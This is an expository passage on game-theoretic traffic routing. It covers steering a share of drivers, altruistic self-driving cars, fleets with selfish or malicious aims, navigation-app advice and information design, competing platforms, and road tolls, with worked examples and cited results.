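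At the optimum, only about 6 per cent of drivers would be on a different road than at equilibrium, and total travel time would be about 7 per cent lower. To reach the optimum, the planner has to control nearly ten times as many drivers as need to move. A partial gain requires far fewer. The smallest road carries only 5.2 per cent of the traffic at equilibrium. Using steered drivers to raise its share to the optimal 8.6 per cent achieves about a third of the possible saving, because few selfish drivers use that road at equilibrium.

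The algorithm also showed that, on parallel roads, a planner who controls a large enough share of the traffic can always enforce the optimum. Korilis and his colleagues had conjectured that this was impossible against infinitely many small users who each take the quickest link.

### Two rules for placing the steered drivers

A planner who steers too few drivers to reach the optimum has to decide where to send them. Under one simple rule, Scale, the planner splits them among the roads in the same proportions as the optimum. Under another, Largest Latency First, the planner works out the optimum and fills the road that is slowest at the optimum to its optimal number of drivers, then the next slowest, until the steered drivers run out.

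Suppose the planner controls half the drivers in Example A. Scale splits them in the same proportion as the optimum, with 1,000 on the short road and 2,000 on the long one. All 3,000 selfish drivers then take the short road, which carries 4,000 again, so the total stays at 180,000 minutes. Largest Latency First puts all 3,000 steered drivers on the long road. The short road then has 3,000 drivers and takes 25 minutes, for a total of 165,000 minutes.

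| Share of drivers steered in A | Total under Scale | Total under Largest Latency First |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 180,000 | 180,000 |
| 50% | 180,000 | 165,000 |
| 67% | 168,889 | 160,000 |
| 80% | 163,200 | 160,000 |
| 100% | 160,000 | 160,000 |

Scale sends some steered drivers to the short road, which is wasteful because selfish drivers would fill that road anyway. Its advantage is that it splits steered drivers between the roads in the same proportions as the system optimum splits all drivers, whereas Largest Latency First gives them the slowest trips.

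For Largest Latency First on parallel roads, Roughgarden proved that the total travel time is at most 1/β times the optimum for any travel-time functions, and at most 4/(3 + β) times the optimum for straight-line functions. Swamy's *The Effectiveness of Stackelberg Strategies and Tolls for Network Congestion Games* gives a short proof of the first limit. Let M be the travel time, at the optimum, on the quickest road to which the rule sends anyone. No selfish driver's trip takes longer than M. If one did, every road that the rule has not completely filled would carry more than its optimal traffic, and the roads would carry more drivers than there are. The steered drivers' roads are therefore no slower than at the optimum, so their total time is at most T_SO. At the optimum, a share β of all drivers would take at least M each, so M is at most 1/β times the average optimal trip. The selfish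 drivers, a share 1 − β, therefore add at most (1 − β)/β times T_SO, which brings the total to at most T_SO/β.

Both limits are exact, as a variation on Example A shows. In this version, the short road's travel time rises in a straight line from zero when empty to 30 minutes with 4,000 drivers. If the planner steers 2,000 of the 6,000 drivers, the others refill the short road and the total travel time stays at 180,000 minutes. The optimum is 150,000, so the ratio is 1.2, which equals 4/(3 + 1/3). If the short road instead takes almost no time until it has nearly 4,000 drivers, the optimum falls towards 60,000 and the ratio rises towards 3, which is 1/β. The worst case occurs when the planner controls exactly as many drivers as would take the long road anyway.

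Swamy also proved that, for any family of travel-time functions whose price of anarchy without steering is at most ρ, steering a share β of drivers by Largest Latency First on parallel roads keeps the ratio to at most β + (1 − β)·ρ. For the fourth-power formula, steering half the drivers lowers the limit from 2.15 to about 1.58. These limits cover the worst case, and the ratio in Example A with half the drivers steered is only 1.03.

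Neither rule always finds the best placement. Roughgarden showed that finding it is NP-hard even for parallel roads with straight-line travel times, so a fast method for all cases probably does not exist. The difficulty seems to come from refilling. Steering a few drivers onto each of several roads achieves nothing, so the planner has to choose which roads to fill, a choice that does not arise with only two roads. For many parallel roads, Kumar and Marathe found a method that comes as close to the best placement as the planner wishes, though getting closer takes more computation.

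### Networks with shared sections

Swamy extended the guarantee to series-parallel networks, which are built by repeatedly joining roads end to end or side by side. On these networks, Largest Latency First keeps the total within 1 + 1/β times the optimum for any travel-time functions. On arbitrary networks, his bounds depend on the family of travel-time functions. When travel times are straight-line functions of traffic and half the drivers are steered, Scale keeps the ratio at or below 1.28, compared with 4/3 without steering.

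No such guarantee exists for arbitrary functions and arbitrary networks. In *Stackelberg Routing in Arbitrary Networks*, Bonifaci, Harks and Schäfer (2010) constructed networks on which the ratio grows in proportion to the network's size under every strategy, unless the planner controls all drivers. These networks have many pairs of origins and destinations. If the planner does not control every driver between a pair, the selfish ones slow a route that would otherwise take no time. The planner cannot fully control every pair, so the damage grows with the number of pairs.

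They also found limits that hold on every network. As noted earlier, selfish drivers never need more total time than the best routing of twice as many drivers. When a share β of drivers is steered well, the factor of two falls to 1 + √(1 − β), or about 1.71 when β is a half. If travel times rise with traffic in a straight line or at a slowing rate, Scale's total time is at most 12 per cent above that of the best possible strategy. In Example A, with half the drivers steered, its total is 9 per cent above the best.

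### Drivers who may not comply

All these results assume that steered drivers stay on their assigned roads. If each driver complies only with some probability and otherwise takes the quicker road, the planner effectively controls fewer people. If the planner in Example A tells everyone to take the long road, more than a third must obey for the instruction to have any effect, and two thirds must obey to reach the optimum. If four in five obey, telling 5,000 drivers is enough to reach the optimum.

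Compliance also becomes harder to get as the plan succeeds. While fewer than 2,000 drivers are steered, both roads take 30 minutes, so obeying neither delays a driver nor improves traffic. With 3,000 steered, an obedient driver's trip takes five minutes longer than it would on the other road, and at the optimum it takes ten minutes longer. *A Cooperative Compliance Control Framework for Socially Optimal Mixed Traffic Routing* (2025) models the probability that a driver follows the assigned route. That probability falls as the route becomes more costly and rises with a refundable toll, which the planner deducts from the digital wallets of drivers who do not comply. Stubborn drivers hardly react to the toll.

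Automating a car does not by itself let a planner choose its route. Brown and Das (2026), in *Congestion Mitigation in Vehicular Traffic Networks with Multiple Operational Modalities*, note that self-driving cars often pick routes much as selfish drivers do, to benefit the person inside. A city with many such cars may therefore have no more steered traffic than before.

### Altruistic drivers

Some drivers or cars might choose roads by marginal cost, counting the external delay as well as their own time, instead of obeying a planner. If Example A has 3,000 such altruists, all on the long road, the short road takes 25 minutes and has an external delay of 15 minutes. Its marginal cost is therefore 40, compared with 30 for the long road, so the altruists stay where they are. The total travel time is 165,000 minutes, the same as under Largest Latency First. As under that strategy, the first 2,000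 altruists don't reduce the total, because other drivers refill the space they leave on the short road.

*Routing Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks with Altruistic Autonomous Agents* (Yi and Wei, 2026) studies this case for self-driving cars on general networks. With travel times of the Bureau of Public Roads type, altruists never raise total travel time on parallel roads, or on sets of parallel roads joined end to end. They make no difference if all routes take equally long when empty, because altruists and selfish drivers then rank the routes alike. The paper also proves that, if travel times rise at least as fast as a straight line, a central controller who takes the selfish drivers' routes as given reaches the same equilibria as independent altruists. A planner who commits first and foresees the selfish drivers' response may do better.

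On other networks a few altruists can do harm. Yi and Wei simulated a version of Braess's network with an additional direct road from origin to destination. When the direct road is slow, total travel time rises as the share of altruists grows from zero to about 5 per cent. In their travel-time functions, the direct road takes 18.3 units of time when empty, and the other routes take about 13.9. An altruist who switches to it therefore loses about 4.41 units, while the other drivers together gain only about 4.38. The others would gain more if they kept to their routes, but the reduced congestion draws more of them onto the route through the cross-link, where each driver delays others on both of the sections that congest most. In this case the increase is less than a tenth of 1 per cent of total travel time.

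For series-parallel networks, *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games* (2020) gives a limit on how much harm a mix of selfish and altruistic drivers can do. The limit is highest when half the traffic is selfish. *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (2011) instead limits the ratio of total travel time to the optimum. For whole vehicles that each choose one of several parallel roads, with travel times that rise linearly with traffic, the ratio is at most (4 − 2β)/(3 − β) when a share β of drivers are altruists. This limit falls from 4/3 with no altruists to 1.2 with half and to 1 when everyone is altruistic.

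### Fleets with aims of their own

A company that routes thousands of cars is also a planner, but it may not aim for the lowest total travel time. Jamróz and Kucharski (2025), in *Detection of coordinated fleet vehicles in route choice urban games*, describe a fleet's aim using two weights, one on its own cars' total travel time and one on everyone else's. A social fleet weights both equally, a selfish fleet counts only its own cars' time, and a malicious fleet tries to make other drivers' trips as long as possible.

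A selfish fleet can still reduce congestion because the company takes into account the delay its cars cause one another. Suppose the fleet has 3,000 of the 6,000 cars in Example A, and the other 3,000 drivers all take the short road. The fleet minimizes its own travel time by sending 500 cars along the short road and 2,500 along the long one. The short road then takes 27.5 minutes, and total travel time for all drivers is 171,250 car-minutes, compared with 165,000 for a social fleet and 180,000 when everyone chooses alone.

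The company's customers, however, average 29.6 minutes, while the independent drivers average 27.5. Under any steady routing, selfish drivers end up on the quickest road, so a fleet travelling between the same two places can never average less time than they do. A company competing for customers therefore has little reason to reduce overall travel time, and may look for a way to keep other drivers from settling into a steady choice of road.

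A malicious fleet can slow other drivers by being unpredictable. Jamróz and Kucharski consider two identical roads where each added car causes more delay than the last, with as many fleet cars as independent drivers. The fleet does the most long-term damage by sending all its cars down one road, chosen at random each day. Suppose there are 3,000 cars of each kind, and each road takes 10 minutes when empty and 20 with 3,000 cars, with delay growing as the fourth power of traffic. If all the cars split evenly, everyone takes 20 minutes. When the fleet switches at random, the independent drivers split evenly and take 61 minutes on days when the fleet is on their road and 11 on other days, an average of 36.

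The fleet's own cars would need 61 minutes every day, so no company could win customers this way on these roads. *Market share maximizing strategies of CAV fleet operators may cause chaos* (2025) studies an operator that alternates between quite different routing patterns to increase its market share, which makes travel times highly variable. The threat is theoretical so far, but it suggests that a regulator should look at how much a fleet's routes vary from day to day as well as at average travel times.

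When there are several operators, each must also consider the others. *When Competition Helps* (2025) models several planners who each route a share of the traffic over repeated rounds. In each round, the human drivers take the quickest routes before the planners route their cars, and cars may defect from their planner's recommendations. This order makes no difference in Example A. If 3,000 human drivers choose first, they all take the short road, and planners who want the lowest total travel time send the other 3,000 cars along the long one.

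### How quickly the short road refills

The theory describes where traffic settles, but not how long that takes. Suppose a planner steers 1,500 drivers onto the long road in Example A, fewer than the 2,000 needed for any lasting gain. If they are a cross-section of all drivers, 1,000 of them previously took the short road and 500 took the long one. On the first morning the short road has 3,000 drivers, and total travel time falls by 15,000 vehicle-minutes. The whole saving disappears once 1,000 selfish drivers have switched from the long road to the short one.

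If these drivers all look at live travel times before setting out, they may switch to the quicker road on the first morning. If 50 of them discover it each day, the road takes 20 working days to refill, and the programme saves about 174,000 vehicle-minutes in the meantime. The equilibrium calculation gives a saving of zero in both cases.

Jamróz and Kucharski expect people to need many days to react to changed conditions, though they say the time-scale is unclear. They therefore study fleets that predict each day's traffic, for example from the day before, and choose the best routes for that day alone. A malicious fleet of this kind would follow the independent drivers from road to road, switching every few days as they moved away. It could do more damage over time than a fleet that commits to a fixed random pattern, and with less erratic travel times, which would make it harder to detect.

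Information probably has the largest effect on how quickly drivers refill the short road. In the Tianjin experiments, the students saw the travel times on both roads, and many switched within a single round. A commuter who has not tried the short road for a year may not know that it has become quicker, but users of a navigation app can see this right away. An app that steers some of its users to the long road while showing the others the quickest route would refill the short road itself, possibly within minutes.

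During a single event, such as a crash, a concert or a weekend of roadworks, most drivers without live information will not react in time. The planner can then use the smaller numbers from the case where nobody reacts. In Example A, steering 2,000 drivers comes close to the optimum. For a commute that repeats for months, 4,000 is the safer figure. A field trial lasting a few weeks, such as Google's in ten US cities in 2026, may fall between the two cases, and its early savings could shrink as drivers adjust.

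## Route recommendations that drivers will follow

In the last section, steered drivers stayed on the road that a planner chose for them. A navigation app usually cannot enforce its routes, so users who expect a quicker trip on another road can take it. Advice can still reduce total travel time if drivers accept a route somewhat slower than the best one, or if the planner knows more than they do about current road conditions.

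### Obedience

Route advice is obedient if no driver expects to save time by ignoring it while everyone else follows theirs. *Information Design in Large Anonymous Games* (Koessler, Scarsini and Tomala, 2021) defines this condition for very large populations. Each morning the planner chooses, perhaps at random, what share of drivers to send to each road, and then randomly selects which drivers to send where. Drivers know the planner's method but see only their own recommendation.

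The system optimum of Example A fails this test, because the 4,000 drivers sent to the long road know that the short road is ten minutes quicker.

Drivers may ignore recommendations even if the planner randomises them so that the two roads take equally long on average. Suppose the planner tosses a coin each morning and sends either 2,000 or all 6,000 drivers to the short road, which is then ten minutes quicker than the long road on quiet mornings and ten minutes slower on crowded ones. Drivers told to take the long road know that the morning is quiet, because nobody gets that message on crowded mornings, so they take the short road instead. Drivers told to take the short road can work out that a crowded morning is three times as likely as a quiet one, because three times as many people get this message on crowded mornings. For them, the short road is on average five minutes slower, so they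 ignore the advice too.

### Why advice changes nothing when travel times are known

The coin toss fails for a general reason. Let X be the number of drivers whom the planner sends to the short road, and let D be the short road's travel time minus the long road's when everyone complies. E[ ] stands for the average over the planner's random choices. A driver hears "short road" with probability X/N, so mornings with a large X weigh more in that driver's calculation, and the expected time difference is E[D·X]/E[X]. Obedience therefore requires

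E[D·X] ≤ 0 for drivers sent to the short road

E[D·(N − X)] ≥ 0 for drivers sent to the long road

D never falls as X rises, because more drivers on the short road cannot make it quicker or the long road slower. The covariance of D and X is therefore never negative, so E[D·X] is at least E[D]·E[X]. The first condition then makes E[D] zero or negative. By the same reasoning, E[D·(N − X)] is at most E[D]·E[N − X], so the second condition makes E[D] zero or positive, and E[D] must be zero.

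So E[D·X] and the covariance are also zero. This is possible only if D is the same for every split the planner might choose. Since its average is zero, D is zero every morning, so the two roads always take equally long, which is the user equilibrium. If the planner never uses one of the roads, only the condition for the other road applies. It makes that road the quickest choice for everyone, which is again an equilibrium.

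In Example A, advice that drivers will follow therefore leaves 4,000 of them on the short road, and every trip takes 30 minutes. Koessler and colleagues prove the result for every road network whose travel times never fall as traffic grows, and for any aim a planner might have, such as keeping cars away from a school.

Other messages, such as forecasts, warnings or coloured maps, do no better than route recommendations, because each driver still turns the message into a choice of road. A planner could recommend that road directly, and drivers would have no more reason to deviate than before. Game theorists call this the revelation principle, and Ambrogio, Cianfanelli and Como (2025), in *On Optimality of Private Information in Bayesian Routing Games*, prove a version of it for road networks. Asking drivers to commit to an app before they hear its advice does not help either. With two roads,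 drivers would rather commit than always take the same road exactly when the two inequalities above hold.

Advice can help where a choice becomes more attractive as more people make it. Koessler and colleagues use the example of a bar that is pleasant when half full and unpleasant when empty or packed. Staying at home costs each person 1, and so does every equilibrium without advice. A mediator who sends half of the people to the bar on two nights in three, and nobody on the third, lowers the average cost to 2/3, and nobody gains by disobeying. Traffic planners cannot use this method because roads do not get quicker as they fill.

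Advice can also help when there are few drivers. In the two-driver commute from the first section, if the drivers are advised to take different roads, neither gains by ignoring the advice, and following it avoids the worse of the two stable outcomes. With many drivers, this gain almost disappears.

### Drivers who accept a slightly slower route

The proof assumes that drivers switch roads to save even a second. But many people do not notice small differences, or prefer a familiar road. Cheng and Jiang (2026), in *How Much Can Approximate Equilibria Change the Social Cost of Selfish Routing?*, ask how much a planner can gain if every driver has a tolerance ε and so accepts any route that takes at most 1 + ε times as long as the quickest one.

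In Pigou's network, with a fraction x of drivers on the narrow road, the others stay on the highway as long as 1 ≤ (1 + ε)·x, so the planner can reduce the share on the narrow road from 1 to 1/(1 + ε). Total travel time is 1 − x·(1 − x), and it therefore falls by

ε / (1 + ε)²

With a tolerance of 10 per cent, 91 per cent of drivers use the narrow road, which takes 54.5 minutes. Total travel time falls by 8.3 per cent, a third of the 25 per cent that the optimum would save. Reaching the optimum requires a tolerance of 100 per cent, because the highway then takes twice as long as the narrow road.

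Cheng and Jiang prove that no set of parallel roads whose travel times are linear in traffic allows a larger reduction. Steeper travel-time curves allow only slightly more. If the narrow road takes x⁴ hours, a 10 per cent tolerance cuts total travel time by 8.9 per cent, although the optimum would cut it by 53 per cent.

Larger networks can allow much larger savings. Suppose a trip consists of ten copies of Pigou's network in a row, and each driver takes the highway in one of them and the narrow road in the other nine, with drivers spread evenly. Every narrow road then carries 90 per cent of the traffic and takes 54 minutes instead of 60, so the trip takes 9.1 hours instead of 10. A driver who ignored the advice and took all ten narrow roads would need 9 hours, 1.1 per cent less. Each driver takes the slower road once and benefits on the other nine stages because other drivers do the same.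 With h stages the saving is about 1/h and the required tolerance about 1/h², so the saving grows with the square root of the tolerance.

On networks built by joining roads side by side and end to end, the number of stages limits this effect. Networks with crossing links, as in Braess's paradox, allow savings of similar size even when no route has more than three sections. The table shows the largest possible reductions in total travel time when travel times rise linearly with traffic.

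| Tolerance | Parallel roads | Any network |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0% | 8.6% |
| 5% | 4.5% | 16.0% |
| 10% | 8.3% | 19.7% |
| 20% | 13.9% | 23.0% |
| 50% | 22.2% | 25.0% |

The right-hand column describes networks designed to reach the limit, and an ordinary city may come nowhere near it.

On the roads of Examples A and B, a modest tolerance goes a long way because the first drivers to move save the most.

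| Tolerance | A: drivers moved | A: share of the possible saving | B: drivers moved | B: share of the possible saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 286 | 27% | 171 | 31% |
| 10% | 545 | 47% | 333 | 56% |
| 20% | 1,000 | 75% | 636 | 87% |
| 33% | 1,500 | 94% | 1,000 | 100% |
| 50% | 2,000 | 100% | 1,000 | 100% |

With a 10 per cent tolerance in Example A, the planner can move 545 drivers from the short road to the long road, saving about 9,400 vehicle-minutes. The short road then takes 27.3 minutes, and the long road's 30 minutes is 10 per cent longer. But the 2,000 drivers already on the long road must also accept the slower route. If they switch to save 2.7 minutes, they refill the short road and the saving disappears. An app whose users accept slower routes therefore saves little time if other drivers switch to the faster road.

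Tolerance without good advice can also make traffic worse. If drivers in Example A are used to the short road and accept 33 minutes on it, 4,600 of them may stay there, which would make total travel time 7.7 per cent higher than at equilibrium. On networks without crossing links, the increase never exceeds the tolerance.

### When the planner knows more than the drivers

The impossibility result also assumes that drivers know the travel-time functions. On many days they do not, because of a crash, ice or roadworks. Economists use the term information design for choosing what to reveal to people who know less than the planner.

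Das, Kamenica and Mirka (2025) apply the idea to traffic in *Reducing Congestion Through Information Design*, which first appeared in 2017. Koessler and colleagues work through their two-road case. The main road adds no time to a trip on a good day and about 60 minutes on a bad day, however many drivers use it. Good and bad days are equally likely. The side road always adds 20 minutes, plus 1.2 minutes for every 1 per cent of drivers who use it.

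| What drivers learn | On the side road, good day | On the side road, bad day | Average extra time, minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8% | 8% | 30.0 |
| Which kind of day it is | 0% | 33% | 30.0 |
| Private advice | 0% | 17% | 28.3 |

Private advice reaches the system optimum here. On a bad day, the planner sends a sixth of the drivers to the side road, and they follow the advice because that road takes 40 extra minutes instead of 60. The other drivers are told to take the main road, which is the same advice everyone gets on a good day. They therefore put the chance of a bad day at 5 in 11, and they stay on the main road because they expect 27 extra minutes there and 29 on the side road. If they knew the day was bad, too many of them would switch to the side road.

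A public message, such as a radio bulletin or a road sign, cannot separate drivers in this way. In *Strategic Information Provision in Routing Games*, Tavafoghi and Teneketzis study two roads with linear travel times, one of which varies from day to day. They prove that no public message changes the average travel time, as long as both roads always carry traffic. Drivers split so that they expect both roads to take equally long, and this time rises linearly with how bad they expect the uncertain road to be. Averaged over many days, the time lost after bad news therefore equals the time gained after good news.

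Private advice reaches the optimum only if the roads vary enough. Let δ be the long road's empty travel time minus the short road's on a given day, with average Δ and variance σ². At the optimum the long road is slower by δ/2, and the number of drivers on it is proportional to 2·b1·N − δ, where b1 is the slope of the short road. These drivers obey if E[δ·(2·b1·N − δ)] ≤ 0, which is the same as

σ² ≥ Δ·(2·b1·N − Δ)

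Tavafoghi and Teneketzis proved this for two roads that slow equally as traffic increases, and Ambrogio and colleagues extended it to roads that slow at different rates and to larger networks. If the two roads are equally quick on average, any amount of variation is enough. If one is usually quicker, the planner needs days on which drivers sent to the other road benefit from following the recommendation.

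In Example B, suppose that an incident adds 60 minutes to the short road on one day in six, and only the planner knows when. On ordinary days the planner sends 2,000 drivers to the long road, which takes 40 minutes while the short road takes 30. On incident days it sends 5,000, and the long road takes 55 minutes while the short road takes 75. For a driver told to take the long road, the probability of an incident is one third, so both roads have an expected travel time of 45 minutes and the condition holds exactly.

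| What drivers learn in Example B | Ordinary day, average minutes | Incident day, average minutes | Average over all days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 33.3 | 73.3 | 40.0 |
| Whether there is an incident | 35.0 | 60.0 | 39.2 |
| Private advice | 33.3 | 58.3 | 37.5 |

Not every driver has to use the app. *Information Design in Non-atomic Routing Games with Partial Participation (2020)* considers planners who can advise only some of the drivers. In this example, up to 1,000 drivers can go without advice, because they all take the short road, which is quicker on average, and the planner wants 1,000 drivers there even on incident days.

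### How fragile such advice is

On incident days, the planner knowingly sends 1,000 drivers into a 75-minute jam, although the long road would take them 55 minutes. These drivers had good reason to follow the advice when they set out, since only one in 21 drivers told to take the short road meets an incident, but some may delete the app afterwards. Ambrogio and colleagues call such a policy fair because everyone making the same trip has the same chance of each message, but that will not console a driver who learns that the planner knew about the jam.

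Whether drivers follow advice also depends on how likely they think an incident is. If the drivers in Example B think that incidents happen on one day in ten instead of one in six, those sent to the long road expect it to take 43 minutes and the short road 40, so they switch. Hu and Ferguson (2026), in *Robust Information Design with Heterogeneous Beliefs in Bayesian Congestion Games*, design advice that drivers will follow even if their beliefs differ from the planner's by up to a chosen amount. Increasing this margin never lowers the average travel time and can raise it. Drivers will follow advice whatever they believe about the odds if it sends them to the roads they would choose knowing the day's conditions, but the result is then no better than if they had full information.

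Regular commuters also learn from experience. Tavafoghi and Teneketzis simulated a planner who advises the same drivers on two successive days. When drivers saw only their advice, the planner did as well as on a single day. The planner did worse when drivers on the uncertain road could observe its condition, or when all drivers could see how much traffic was on their own road. In some cases the best policy was to reveal everything on the second day, which removed any reason to try the uncertain road on the first day just to learn about it.

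So advice of this kind suits crashes and bad weather, which drivers cannot easily check for themselves, better than an ordinary morning peak.

### When more information makes traffic worse

Telling all drivers everything does no harm in the two-road models above, but it can when travel times are curved. Suppose one road takes 60·y² minutes when a share y of drivers use it, and the other takes 60·(1 − y) minutes, plus another 60 on every second day. Drivers average 40.6 minutes if they do not know which kind of day it is and 41.5 if they do, because on bad days they all crowd onto the first road. Tavafoghi and Teneketzis show that the best public message reveals nothing for some pairs of curves and everything for others. *Avoiding Unintended Consequences (2022)* also warns that sharing all information can degrade performance.

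The effect of traffic information also depends on how many drivers receive it. Liu, Amin and Schwartz (2016), in *Information Heterogeneity in Bayesian Congestion Games*, compare drivers with accurate information to drivers with poorer information. The well-informed drivers have shorter travel times only while their share is below a threshold. Above it, both groups take equally long. Past a second threshold, which is no higher than the first, informing more drivers no longer reduces total travel time and may increase it.

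Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2016) show in *Informational Braess' Paradox* that on some networks, drivers who learn of a route they did not know end up with longer trips. This cannot happen with two parallel roads, for the same reason that a new parallel road cannot slow drivers down. Acemoglu and colleagues also prove that the worst-case loss is no greater with partly informed drivers than in ordinary user equilibrium. Ignorance can add to the loss on a particular network, but it therefore does not raise the general limit of 4/3 for straight-line travel times.

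More information can also unsettle traffic that would otherwise stay near equilibrium. Krall, Burg and colleagues (2021), in *Obscuring digital route choice information prevents delay-induced congestion*, simulated two identical roads whose drivers tend to choose the one with the shorter reported travel time. Traffic settled when the reports were current, but when they were too old, drivers kept joining a road that had been quick earlier. The swings in traffic between the roads grew until both jammed, even though they could have carried the traffic.

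Krall and colleagues found two remedies, which also worked in a simulated grid of streets. An app can average the travel times it reports over a longer period, which dampens the swings, or it can withhold the reports from some drivers. Averaging does harm if the reports are nearly current, because it makes them older. *Signalling and obfuscation for congestion control (2014)* also finds that withholding some information lowers the total cost, in models where drivers differ in how fast they react or how much they dislike risk. *Stability of Information-Based Routing in Dynamic Transportation Networks (2026)* describes a class of signals based on traffic density that return traffic to equilibrium after a disturbance. The guarantee holds only while traffic is flowing freely.

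The AI agents that chose between two identical roads could also do worse with extra facts. When Ezaki and colleagues added the previous day's travel times to the tip about the emptier road, the agents' average trip rose from 64 minutes to 80, because too many of them now followed the tip. Adding the same figures to the tip with the warning shortened the average from 95 minutes to 86, so whether a fact helps depends on what it is added to. Human players may adapt better. *Congestion Information and Efficiency* reports a laboratory experiment in which giving everyone congestion information reduced efficiency in the early rounds but improved it in the long run.

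### Several platforms at once

Most cities have more than one navigation app. *Fragmented Obedient Equilibria in Routing Games* (Wang and Anastasopoulos, 2026) models platforms that each have a fixed group of users and try to minimise those users' total travel time. Users ignore a recommendation if they expect to save more than a set amount of time by doing so.

If users have no tolerance and know the travel times, competition between platforms does not change the outcome on two roads. Each platform's advice must satisfy the two obedience inequalities for its own users. Summing these over all platforms gives the inequalities for all users together, so the result is again the user equilibrium.

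If users follow whatever advice they get, the outcome depends heavily on the number of platforms, because each platform behaves like a selfish fleet and ignores the delay its users cause to people who do not use it. With K equal platforms in Example A, each sends 4,000/(K + 1) users to the short road. The table compares this case with platforms whose users have a 10 per cent tolerance and get the same kind of advice every day.

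| Platforms | Drivers on the short road | How much slower the long road is | Share of the possible saving | Share with a 10% tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 50% | 100% | 47% |
| 2 | 2,667 | 29% | 89% | 47% |
| 4 | 3,200 | 15% | 64% | 47% |
| 8 | 3,556 | 8% | 40% | 40% |

With up to four platforms, users' patience limits how many drivers the platforms can move. With eight, the platforms want to move fewer drivers than their users would accept, so making users more patient would have no effect.

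Wang and Anastasopoulos find the same pattern on a version of Braess's network in which the average trip takes 1.25 time units at the optimum and 1.5 at the user equilibrium. When users tolerate a loss of 0.05 units, the average is about 1.43 with one, two, four or eight platforms. When they tolerate 0.25, the average comes close to 1.25 with one or two platforms, but stays near 1.32 with four and 1.39 with eight. These gaps remain even when users accept any route. The calculation covers one small network, and they do not claim that more platforms always mean longer trips.

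Their users also cannot change platform, which real drivers can easily do. In Example A with two platforms and fully compliant users, the average user travels for 27 minutes, while someone who deletes the app and always takes the short road travels for 23.3 minutes. The users therefore have a reason to leave, as with the selfish fleet.

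## Tolls on the shorter road

At the system optimum of Example A, the short road is ten minutes quicker, so advice cannot keep enough drivers on the long road. A toll equal to the value of ten minutes of a driver's time removes that advantage. Drivers can still choose either road, but they now weigh money as well as time.

### Charging for the external delay

The standard toll is the external delay at the optimum. On a road that carries x* drivers there,

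toll = x* · t'(x*)

A marginal-cost or Pigouvian toll charges each driver for the external delay, which is the time they add to other drivers' trips. Drivers then choose roads by marginal cost, so their own choices produce the optimum. In Example A, the toll is equivalent to 2,000 · 1/200 = 10 minutes on the short road and nothing on the long one. If drivers value their time at 30 cents a minute, the toll is $3. With 2,000 drivers, the short road takes 20 minutes, and the toll brings the total to the equivalent of 30 minutes, the same as the long road. In Example B, the external delays are 20 minutes on the short road and 10 on the long one.

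The table gives all amounts in minutes, with tolls converted at the drivers' value of time.

| Case | Average travel time | Time plus toll, every driver | Revenue, vehicle-minutes | Average cost after refunding the revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, no toll | 30.0 | 30 | 0 | 30.0 |
| A, short road 10 | 26.7 | 30 | 20,000 | 26.7 |
| B, no toll | 35.0 | 35 | 0 | 35.0 |
| B, short road 10 | 33.3 | 40 | 40,000 | 33.3 |
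| B, short road 20, long road 10 | 33.3 | 50 | 100,000 | 33.3 |

In Example A, each driver's time and toll together still come to 30 minutes, and the revenue equals the total time saved. In Example B, a toll of 10 minutes on the short road leaves every driver five minutes worse off. Together the drivers lose 30,000 minutes, while the toll authority collects tolls worth 40,000 minutes. Drivers come out ahead only if the money is returned to them, and an equal share is worth 6 minutes and 40 seconds each.

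Both tolls reduce congestion, but a commuter who does not expect to get any of the revenue back is therefore right to see no benefit in the toll in Example A and a loss in Example B. A promise about the revenue matters as much to drivers as the toll itself. The lack of benefit to commuters probably explains part of the resistance to road pricing. Li, Skopalik and Uetz (2026), in *Selfish routing games with priority lanes*, note that even small congestion fees often meet low public acceptance.

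The examples are typical. Cole, Dodis and Roughgarden (2005), in *How Much Can Taxes Help Selfish Routing?*, prove that marginal-cost tolls never lower time plus toll on a network with one origin, one destination and travel times that are straight-line functions of traffic. By the halving relation between equilibrium and optimum, when every road is tolled, each driver's time plus toll equals the travel time without tolls if traffic doubled. In Example B that is 50 minutes, the equilibrium time with 12,000 drivers.

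### Charges that nobody refunds

Some charges, such as a low speed limit or a deliberate queue at the entrance to a road, bring in no money, and others bring in money that is impractical to refund. In both cases the charge counts as a loss, and the aim is to lower travel time plus charge.

On parallel roads, a charge that varies smoothly with traffic cannot lower drivers' costs, counting both travel time and the charge. If the charge changes the split, some road carries more drivers than at the user equilibrium, so a trip on it takes at least as long as everyone's trip did before. All drivers bear the same cost at the new equilibrium, so each bears at least as much as before. Christodoulou and colleagues prove this for any number of parallel roads. For travel times that rise linearly with traffic, the worst-case price of anarchy therefore remains 4/3.

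Tolls can do more on networks with shared sections. In Braess's network, where the new link raised every trip from 90 minutes to two hours, a toll worth 30 minutes on that link empties it, so every trip returns to 90 minutes and nobody pays. Marginal-cost tolls would produce the same traffic but charge 30 minutes on each narrow section, so each driver's time and toll would still total two hours. For straight-line travel times, Cole and colleagues prove that even the best unrefunded tolls reduce drivers' combined time and tolls no further than closing roads would.

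On parallel roads, a toll that jumps can succeed where a smooth one fails. Suppose the short road in Example A is free with up to 2,000 drivers, but everyone on it pays a toll worth ten minutes if there are more. With 2,000 drivers, the trip takes 20 minutes and nobody pays. One more driver would trigger the toll and face a combined travel time and toll of slightly more than 30 minutes, so that driver stays on the long road. The drivers on the short road keep the entire saving of 20,000 minutes.

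Christodoulou and colleagues design such charges for two roads with straight-line travel times when the number of drivers is not known in advance. Their simple scheme caps traffic on the short road only if that road slows more than four times as much per added car as the long one. The cap is the number of drivers at which the optimum starts to use the long road. Under this scheme, drivers' total cost never exceeds 5/4 of the lowest possible total travel time. The threshold is four because the worst cases with and without a cap are equal at that slope ratio. Without a cap, the ratio of total cost to the lowest possible travel time peaks just before drivers start using the long road, and the peak is 5/4. With a cap, the loss occurs in heavy traffic, when the short road could take more cars, and the ratio approaches 5/4.

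A refined scheme applies a limited charge only when traffic is within a certain range, so that the short road can fill up again when demand is very high. It lowers the worst case to between 1.191 and 1.192, and no other scheme of this kind can do better. Neither scheme determines which drivers get the quick road. Drivers might compete for it by setting out earlier, which would offset some of the gain.

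### Why one road can stay free, and when that fails

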